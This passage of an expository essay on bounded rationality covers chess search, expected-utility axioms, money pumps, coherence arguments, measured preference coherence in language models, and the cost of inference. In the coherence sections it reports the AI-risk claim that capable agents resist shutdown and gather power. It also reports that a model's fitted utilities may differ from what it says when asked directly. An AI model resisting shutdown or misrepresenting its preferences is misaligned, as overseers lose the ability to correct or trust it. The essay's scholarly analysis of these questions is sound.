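# Formal and empirical foundations for theories of bounded rationality and intelligence

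## What it means to ground a theory of rationality

A theory of rationality is an account of how an agent ought to form beliefs and choose actions, or of how real agents do so. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists work on such theories. Formal approaches start from axioms, theorems and idealised agents, while empirical approaches start from findings about how people, animals or existing AI systems think and decide. The two meet most often in the study of bounded rationality, which is rationality for agents with limited information, time and computing power.

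### Perfect play and real players

Chess illustrates both routes. It has no chance or hidden information, and a rule against endless play makes every game finite, so each position falls into one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could in principle find out which. The machine would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards from the final positions, assuming that each side always picks its best move. In Shannon's description, if two players could do this, one would resign or they would agree to a draw before either had moved.

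The list is too long to examine. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10<sup>120</sup>. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, though these figures actually give about 10<sup>106</sup> years. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries. Perfect play therefore has an exact definition, but neither method will ever produce it.

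One response keeps the mathematics but asks which program is best for a given machine. In their 1995 computer-science paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian imagined a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory playing chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. Eight megabytes is 2<sup>26</sup> bits, so the machine can hold at most 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs. That number is enormous but finite, so at least one program must have the best expected results under the time limit. That program is the right one for that machine, whether or not its moves are perfect. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not say which program it was.

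Another response is to study people who play well. Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist and international chess player Adriaan de Groot showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. De Groot (1978) recalls in *Thought and Choice in Chess* that he expected the masters to do better than weaker players and to calculate deeper. The masters did do better, but they didn't calculate deeper.

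In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for the source of chess skill in what players see. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each viewed middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds and then rebuilt them from memory. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon inferred that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks". Someone who can hold only about five items in short-term memory can still remember 20 or more pieces if each item is a group of four or five. The study tested only three players, however, and in later experiments strong players kept an edge on random boards too, though a much smaller one than on real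 positions.

### Expected utility

"Best expected results" is a phrase from the standard formal theory of choice, which tells an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a prospect *P* is a list of possible consequences *x<sub>i</sub>* with their probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, and its value is

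$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where *u* is the agent's utility function. Take a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances, and a worse one with the same stakes that loses two times in three. If utility simply equals money, the even bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and the worse one ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. The agent should prefer the even bet, and should also prefer it to not betting, which is worth 0. But the utilities are the agent's own. Someone short of cash, for whom losing €10 counts as −25 and winning €20 as 20, gets −2.5 from the even bet and does well to decline it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms ranks prospects as this formula does.

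The probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, anything certain must have probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive alternatives is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. Bayesian updating is the corresponding rule for learning. After an agent learns evidence *E*, its credence (degree of belief) in a hypothesis *H* becomes its old probability for *H* and *E* together, divided by its old probability for *E*.

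### Simon's proposal

Herbert Simon, co-author of the chess experiment, had by then been objecting to this ideal for almost twenty years. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with a kind that organisms could achieve with the information they can get and the computing they can do. Global rationality requires people to assign a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what each action will bring or at least how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people do or can perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

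Simon's alternative is called satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, a threshold for what is good enough, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. A man selling his house might set the threshold at $15,000. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because offers arrive one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

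If the seller knows how likely the various offers are on each day, he can calculate his threshold. The best threshold for today is the price he can expect on average if he refuses today and chooses well from tomorrow on. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to be 12, 14, 16 or 18 thousand dollars, and he must sell by Friday. On Friday he has to take the best offer, which averages 15. On Thursday he should therefore accept only 16 or 18, so his expected price on Thursday morning is ½ × 17 + ½ × 15 = 16. On Wednesday, then, an offer of 16 is only just worth taking. The calculation is easy, but it requires the distribution of offers for every remaining day, and Simon argued that people seldom know it. A seller who doesn't know it starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in until one meets it, without using probabilities. More generally, Simon suggested that aspirations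 rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

Simon also tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. He had to examine fewer than 100 of them because he looked for a clearly winning line and dropped a candidate move once Black had a good answer to it.

He acknowledged that he had little data behind any of this. Psychology could not yet supply what he needed, so he relied on common experience of how people choose. He thought his model might have normative as well as descriptive value, and he granted that comparing the rationality of two procedures usually requires constructing a broader criterion that covers both. His work is therefore hard to assign to either route. Russell and Subramanian later complained that work on satisficing described various real agents but had not produced a general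 framework for prescribing what a limited agent should do. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, doubted that anyone would find one "right" theory, since there are many ways to weaken the ideal and people's strengths and limitations in reasoning vary so much.

### Standards, descriptions and advice

Simon mentions normative and descriptive value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third term, prescriptive. A normative theory gives the standard for judging decisions, a descriptive theory covers what agents do, and a prescriptive theory covers how to advise a particular agent, given its abilities.

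In arithmetic, for example, the normative standard is Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers through succession (each number has a next one) and mathematical induction. A descriptive theory might explain how people do sums, how animals judge quantity, or how a computer handles very long numbers. A six-year-old's mistakes are evidence for such a theory, but they do not refute the axioms. A curriculum is prescriptive and has to suit the learner. Teachers do not teach six-year-olds by reading them the axioms, and a good curriculum for children differs from a good one for adults, even though 7 + 5 is 12 for both.

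The separation is only partial, because describing behavior depends in part on the standard used to judge it. A psychologist who studies a child's sums assumes that the child is trying to add. If the child answers "75" to "7 and 5", the child has either added badly or correctly joined two numerals, and the psychologist cannot tell which without assuming what the task is.

The analogy has a weakness, which the Encyclopedia concedes. Numbers are fairly clear-cut, but the same expected-utility formula may represent a person who deliberates about her welfare, a person who only acts as if she did, or an organism's contribution to the fitness of its kind. It is an open question whether axioms can capture the standard for human rationality the way Peano's axioms capture arithmetic.

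### Four jobs for a foundation

When people say that a theory of rationality rests on mathematics or on evidence, they may mean that this foundation sets the standard for judging choices, describes the limits within which agents work, supports the claim that a method succeeds, or explains why agents behave as they do. The same theory may have a formal foundation for one of these purposes and an empirical foundation for another.

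Formal work has an obvious claim to setting the standard of rationality. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, observes that his field exists to improve decisions, which requires knowing what a good decision is. Data on what people do, however extensive, do not supply that criterion. But facts about the limits on what people can compute also bear on the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses an argument by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about the rule that one should not hold inconsistent beliefs. For 140 logically independent beliefs there are 2<sup>140</sup> combinations of true and false, about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, and by the Encyclopedia's figure a very fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check them. Some epistemologists conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard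 for humans.

Defenders of the ideal respond by comparing it to a first model of forces in physics, which leaves out friction. They say that no human meets the ideal, but better reasoners come closer to it. Critics reply that physicists add friction back in later, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Psychologists' data cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on whether "ought" implies "can" and on what an ideal is for.

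Some limits on reasoning can be calculated, while others have to be measured. Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> is nearly pure arithmetic, though its figure of 30 legal moves came from de Groot's averages over many master games. How much a person can hold in mind cannot be derived mathematically. The psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items in 1956, and later work has suggested as few as four. Chase and Simon's account of the master's memory depends on an estimate of this kind.

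Evidence that a method succeeds can come from proof, as in Nim, or from experience, as in chess. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10 and 11) form such a position. This rule has been proved, so recorded games would add no support for it. Shannon knew of no such formula for chess and doubted that one would ever be found. His proposed program therefore scored positions by rules of thumb, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. He described rules like these as generalisations from many games, with only statistical validity. The other half of his program, which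 looks a few moves ahead and assumes the best reply each time, comes directly from game theory.

Explaining behaviour depends most heavily on observation. The finding that chess masters search no deeper than weaker players could not have been derived from the definition of perfect play, and de Groot had expected the opposite. Many economists have accepted less than an explanation of this kind. Under Milton Friedman's "as if" methodology, a model may treat people as utility maximisers as long as it fits their choices, regardless of how they think. Simon wanted to explain how people search and when they stop, which required facts his own model lacked. If two different moves force checkmate, a player will normally play whichever she notices first, and Simon conceded that no theory predicted the order in which she would look. Formal theory still has some role here, because understanding a search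 requires knowing what would count as success.

### Rationality and intelligence

The words "rationality" and "intelligence" are often used together, and some researchers have treated them as one concept. Russell and Subramanian report that Doyle proposed in 1983 to define artificial intelligence as the computational study of rational behaviour, which in effect equates the two.

In ordinary use, rationality and intelligence mean different things. Rationality is how well an agent's beliefs and choices meet some standard, given its goals and information. Even a perfectly rational agent need not know everything, because it calculates expected utility from its own beliefs. Intelligence is an agent's capacity to learn, solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. A chess beginner with a minute left who plays the one safe move he understands may be choosing rationally, while a grandmaster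 who looks for a brilliant move until her time runs out is using her greater intelligence badly.

They may also differ in how easily they reduce to one scale. Expected utility gives each option a single number. In 1955, Simon thought that computers would score at genius level on some factors of a comprehensive intelligence test where people did terribly, and the reverse on others. Researchers still disagree about whether a single formula could capture intelligence.

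## Coherence axioms and what they prove

The best-known mathematical argument for maximising expected utility is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives it from a few coherence axioms. Some writers on AI go further and conclude that any agent clever enough to avoid needless losses must maximise expected utility. That conclusion needs several premises besides the theorem, and most of the dispute is about them.

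### The four axioms

Let *P* ⪰ *Q* mean that the agent likes prospect *P* at least as much as prospect *Q*. If *P* ⪰ *Q* holds and *Q* ⪰ *P* does not, the agent strictly prefers *P*, or *P* ≻ *Q* for short. If both hold, it is indifferent. The expression *pP* + (1 − *p*)*R* stands for a compound prospect that gives the agent *P* with probability *p* and *R* otherwise. The axioms apply to all prospects *P*, *Q* and *R*:

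- Completeness: *P* ⪰ *Q* or *Q* ⪰ *P*.
- Transitivity: if *P* ⪰ *Q* and *Q* ⪰ *R*, then *P* ⪰ *R*.
- Continuity: if *P* ≻ *Q* ≻ *R*, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *pP* + (1 − *p*)*R* ≻ *Q* ≻ *qP* + (1 − *q*)*R*.
- Independence: if *P* ≻ *Q*, then *pP* + (1 − *p*)*R* ≻ *pQ* + (1 − *p*)*R* for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

Completeness and transitivity together make up the ordering condition. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* for which

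$$P \succeq Q \iff V(P) \ge V(Q)$$

where *V* is expected utility, calculated with *u*. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

An example shows how the proof works. A woman prefers a week in the mountains to a week by the sea, and a week by the sea to a week at home. We set *u*(mountains) = 1 and *u*(home) = 0, then offer her a choice between the sea for certain and a gamble between mountains and home. By continuity, she takes the gamble when the chance of mountains is close enough to 1, refuses it when the chance is close enough to 0, and is indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is 0.7, then *u*(sea) = 0.7. By independence, she is also indifferent when this gamble replaces the sea in any larger prospect. A half chance of the sea and a half chance of home is therefore as good to her as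 a 35% chance of the mountains with home otherwise, and worse than a 40% chance.

The 0.7 is a record of her choices, which she made without consulting it. The theorem provides a compact description of such choices. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs and infinitely many prospects, but if the axioms hold, 500 numbers are enough to work out every choice among them.

Real preferences can break each axiom. A parent breaks continuity if she would not accept any chance of her child's death, however small, to turn €1 into €2, because she treats one outcome as infinitely worse than another. Many people break independence in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. They prefer €1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of €5 million, an 89% chance of €1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million.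 Let *u* be 0 for nothing, 1 for €5 million and *x* for €1 million. The first preference requires *x* > 0.10 + 0.89*x*, which means 0.11*x* > 0.10. The second requires 0.10 > 0.11*x*, so no value of *x* satisfies both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several theories, built by economists and psychologists, that give up independence to accommodate such choices. Other people conclude that the choosers have made a mistake. The theorem is true on both views, so it can't be used to settle which is right.

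### Money pumps

The traditional argument that breaking an axiom is a mistake is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay €1 to swap any item for one it prefers. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A). If the agent owns A, a trader can offer it C for A and €1, then B for C and €1, then A for B and €1. The agent accepts all three trades, so it owns A again and is €3 poorer.

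This works on an agent that considers each offer on its own. An agent that knows all three offers in advance, and knows that its first refusal will end the trading, can reason backwards from the last offer, which it would accept, finishing with A. Accepting the middle offer therefore means giving up C for A and paying another €2, and it would rather keep C. So, with its preferences still cyclic, it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and leaves with C for €1, an outcome it prefers to what it started with.

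Philosophers have long known that agents can avoid exploitation without making their preferences consistent. *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy, 2014) argues that parallel objections also defeat a newer, "synchronic" pump meant to avoid them. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) had already formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and proved that behaviour can be invulnerable while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

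Cyclic preferences are still awkward when A, B and C are all available at once, because whichever option the agent takes, it will prefer one of the others. This is a reason to want transitivity even if no trader is there to exploit the agent, but it does not show that the agent will lose anything.

How often people have cyclic preferences is also less clear than it once seemed. Psychologists long regarded intransitive choices as common and as a sign of irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later reassessments found that the experiments often failed to distinguish inconsistency at one moment, which the axioms exclude, from changes of mind over time, which they allow. Intransitive choices over time can even be beneficial. An animal's present options can indicate which food will soon disappear or come back, and an animal that uses this information to eat as much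 as possible may choose intransitively.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. With that definition, the argument for the larger conclusion runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable agent will not knowingly follow a dominated strategy.
2. If an agent's preferences break any of the four axioms, someone can lead it into a dominated strategy even though it knows every offer in advance.
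3. So a sufficiently capable agent has preferences that satisfy the four axioms.
4. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent with such preferences maximises expected utility.

Writers on AI risk often add that such an agent will visibly pursue goals, gather resources and power because these help with almost any goal, and resist being switched off.

Only the fourth line is a theorem, but people have often cited "coherence theorems" for the whole argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He went through the results that usually get the name and found none stating that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following dominated strategies. Domination doesn't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Leonard Savage's version, which derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

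Dutch book results concern sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. If someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth €1 if it doesn't. She spends €1.20 and gets back €1 whether or not it rains. This is a good argument against her credences, which add up to more than 1, but it gives her no reason to prefer one thing to another. The Complete Class Theorem from statistics comes closer, since it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

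Some of Thornley's critics thought he was quibbling about a word. An obvious repair is to establish each axiom with a money pump and then apply the theorem. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a pump for every axiom. Such arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent responds to a series of offers, so their conclusions are not theorems. Gustafsson also acknowledges that his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If the pump for completeness fails, the others lose their support.

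### Preference gaps

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when facing two options. If it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it looks indifferent, but Thornley points out that there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case she has a preference gap between the egg and the album, and her preferences are incomplete.

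A gap is easy to represent mathematically with two utility functions instead of one, if she prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher. Suppose the egg scores 10 and the album 8 on one function, and they score 6 and 9 on the other. If a dollar adds 0.1 on both, she will prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but with or without the dollar, she will not prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. Agents that hold a set of probability distributions instead of one can have gaps for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and mathematicians have worked on theories without it since the 1960s.

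In the pump for completeness, the woman starts with the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. The trader then offers to swap the album for the egg less one dollar, and she may accept again, since she doesn't prefer the album to that. If she accepts both offers, she ends up a dollar poorer than if she had kept the egg. But she could have refused either offer without going against her preferences, whereas the cyclic agent preferred to make every trade.

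Thornley's remedy is a rule against taking any option you like less than one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, she will not accept the egg less a dollar, so she keeps the album. The rule blocks every pump of this kind. It also never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would make her act against a preference only if, say, it ruled out B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes even less than B. But then, by transitivity, she would also like C less than A, and she would have kept A because she could foresee that both later options were worse.

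An agent can lack a preference between two goods and still have a policy about swapping them, so the objection that it will accept whichever swaps complete the pump assumes what needs proving. A better objection is that the rule makes the agent's choices depend on the past. Two agents with identical tastes and options may choose differently because one of them turned down an egg last week. It is hard to say whether this is a defect, since people who keep to a plan behave that way too. The foresight condition is also demanding. Without foresight, an agent might give up the egg and then find that everything still on offer is worse. Thornley answers that the agent's ignorance is then to blame, not its preferences. This is a reasonable defence of the agent's rationality, but it helps less with predicting how real agents will behave, because they rarely know every offer in advance.

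Some researchers want to design machines that depart from the axioms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, considered a machine that learns what a person wants from her choices. If she has to choose between options she cannot compare, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the machine will infer that she is less rational than she is. They also proposed dropping continuity for shutdown instructions, so that no gain on a task could outweigh obeying them. In an ordinary utility function, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite value placed on obedience. Their argument is mathematical and concerns how to design machines, so it leaves open what machines trained in other ways will be like.

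### Whether any behaviour fits some utility function

The step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals has its own difficulty. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued that expected utility by itself excludes no behaviour. Take any agent, and let *π*(*h*) be the action it takes after history *h*, where a history includes everything that has happened so far. Define

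$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent always gets the highest utility available. This is true of a creature that lies twitching on the ground, and of the agent that paid €3 to end up with A again, which on this account wanted exactly that series of trades. The research group AI Impacts grants the point in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*

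The money pump argument depends on what counts as an outcome. It assumes that the agent cares about which item it owns and how much money it has, and not about how it got there. If outcomes are only final holdings, some sensible people count as irrational, such as a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If outcomes are instead whole histories, nobody's behaviour is ever cyclic, because no history occurs twice. The axioms don't specify how finely to describe outcomes, so any prediction requires an assumption about what the agent cares about.

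The main reply comes from Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that any behaviour is logically compatible with coherence, but thinks what matters is how coherence changes the probabilities. She also argues that coherence is a relation between behaviour and what goes on inside the agent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices. But if the program wants its user to have both a good membership and money, it has a reason to change, and so do its makers. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a couple happily sitting in it and the other with a couple who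 cannot agree where to go. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

Grace expects such changes to be small and to reduce waste. For example, a creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would more likely settle on twelve than come to value some exact sequence of swaps. By wasting less, it would push harder towards whatever it wants, and so look more goal-directed. She offers these as plausible hypotheses, and concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

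Grace's reply answers the claim that coherence has no consequences, but it depends on agents having preferences that exist apart from their behaviour, and she admits that it is unclear which internal states should count. Another defence of the original argument is that if developers reward a system for the state it ends up in, training will tend to remove circular behaviour, including any preference for going in circles. This is plausible for systems trained that way, but it relies mainly on a fact about training and little on the theorem.

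### Coherence in language models

Researchers can measure whether capable systems become more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. Each question presented two events, and the model had to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. The team asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers into a probability of preferring one event to the other. Asking about every pair was impractical, so they concentrated on pairs that looked informative.

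They then fitted a utility to each event that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². To predict how often the model prefers *x* to *y*, they divided the gap between the two means by the standard deviation of the difference:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted probability is Φ(*z*), the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. If the kayak's mean is one unit above the horse's and each variance is ½, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

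Larger models fitted this description better. They were more decisive, and the chance that their preferences among three randomly chosen events formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. In response to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

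This is evidence of a trend and against the view that such models produce random opinions, but it is weaker evidence for the axioms. Many of the triples must have been easy, since almost any way of answering will rank a kayak above an asteroid impact. The 500 events form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate just under 1% could still leave about 200,000 cycles, and one cycle is enough for a money pump. The study also didn't try a money pump on the models, which answered separate questions and never faced a series of trades.

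Completeness is even harder to test with forced choices, because they don't allow the answer "I can't compare these". Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as an acknowledged proxy. But a model that wavers between two events might be indifferent, might have a preferential gap, or might favour whichever option comes first, which averages out to 50% when both orders are pooled. Thornley's test would separate the first two by adding $10 to the kayak and checking whether the wavering stops.

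The answers are more stable under some changes than others. The team asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and in the middle of long programming tasks, and the utilities stayed much the same. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the team noted that the model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly, in which case the fitted utilities, the denial or both are a poor guide to what it would do.

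The study also contains a result that points away from coherence, although it does not present the result that way. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months. In more capable models, the value of delayed money fit a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse preferences as time passes. Suppose an agent values a sum *M* due in *n* months at *M*/(1 + *n*). It prefers $100 now to $150 next month, because 100 is more than 75. A year earlier it would have preferred the $150, at about 10.7 against 7.7. A trader could charge it for switching to the larger sum and charge it again for switching back. The questions all compared money now with money later, so they don't show whether the models' preferences would reverse. Such a reversal would not break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which concern preferences at one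 moment, but it would expose the agent to the kind of loss that the argument for coherence relies on.

### Errors that vary from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes in *The Hot Mess of AI* and found a less orderly picture. They put the same questions to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors have no consistent direction scores 1.

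The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since overtaken by more capable systems. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were markedly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This does not prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because its attempt has already gone wrong. Indeed, when the team gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all except Sonnet 4.

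Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging many answers reduced variance as expected, but an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

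Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. The large model has less error and less variance, but its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small model. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that their tasks had clear targets, and that bias could come to dominate as a system improves if developers train it towards the wrong target.

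The two studies use "coherence" for different things, so they do not contradict each other. An agent that reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no variance, but a trader could exploit it by repeatedly charging it to swap one option for the next. An agent that satisfies every axiom may still vary from run to run, because it may choose at random between options it values equally. Both studies bear on the premise that capable agents will come to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, not on the theorem itself, which would hold even if nothing satisfied them. A closer test of that premise would offer an AI agent real trades during a long task, describe the outcomes in advance, and count how often the agent finished with less than it could have kept.

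## Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

Coherent credences must obey the axioms of probability, which leave no room for doubt about mathematics. Leonard Savage pointed out the difficulty in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but he suspected that any such allowance would lead to paradox. He admits that he cannot demonstrate this in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

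Uncertainty about logic and mathematics is a problem for most formal models of decision making because they assume logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

### Why the axioms demand certainty

If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the sentence is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. It must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the sentence is false, the same reasoning gives its negation probability 1, so a credence of 10% in the sentence violates the probability axioms whether it is true or false.

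Bayesian updating handles uncertainty about empirical facts well. If a computer's output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, an observer has to look at the coin to learn how it landed. But if the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, an observer who knows the program can work out the answer by reasoning, with no new observation. Bayesian updating doesn't describe how such reasoning should change the observer's beliefs.

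A bookie can also easily make a Dutch book against someone who doesn't know the digit. Suppose she has credence 0.1 that it is a 7, so she will sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays €1 if it is. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 buys the ticket and gains 90 cents. Her loss was certain from the start, because the digit could not have been anything else. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that this makes the standard test implausibly strong, since the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the seller doesn't.

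Assuming logical omniscience also distorts accounts of how evidence supports theories. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions when Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, and physicists took the explanation as strong support for the new theory. A logically omniscient agent would have gained nothing from Einstein's calculation, because it would already have known what general relativity implies and counted Mercury's orbit in its favour. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

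### The cost of exact inference

Omniscience is a strong idealisation because agents cannot always work out the missing facts with little computation. No program can sort all the sentences of arithmetic into theorems and non-theorems, and many questions that a program can answer take far too long to answer. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

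No known method is fast for all Bayesian inference problems. Forty yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations, so researchers often use a Bayesian network, which records only how each variable depends on a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is still NP-hard. A fast general method for it would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method, such as satisfying many logical constraints at once.

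Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, found the same difficulty in decisions with very few options. The agent in this model knows its options, utilities and prior probabilities, and has a full description of the process that produced its evidence. But it has to calculate how probable that evidence is in each state of the world.

Liu proved that no polynomial-time rule always picks the best option, unless one option is best in every state. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. For example, suppose a regulator must approve or ban a drug. Approval is worth 10 if the drug is safe and 2 if it is dangerous, while a ban is worth 4 if it is safe and 8 if it is dangerous. She should approve if the probability of danger is below ½. Liu shows how to construct a testing process for which one particular report leaves that probability at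 0.4 + 0.2*z*, where *z* is the share of input combinations that make a formula true. The regulator then has to know whether more than half of the combinations make the formula true, and with 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10<sup>30</sup> of them.

Accepting a less than optimal decision doesn't help much. The regulator can secure at least 40% of the best expected utility, whatever the report, by banning every drug. But if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic rule guarantees 41% after every possible report. She can do better if she only needs good results on average and the number of possible reports is limited. She can then simulate the testing process many times, count how often each report appears when the drug is safe and when it is dangerous, and choose accordingly. This method fails when there are exponentially many possible reports.

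These results concern the worst case. Real drug trials are not built around hard formulas, so they may be much easier to interpret. But Liu's regulator knows exactly how her evidence arose and still can't tell what it implies, so she has the same problem as Savage's bettor.

### Responses that keep the standard theory

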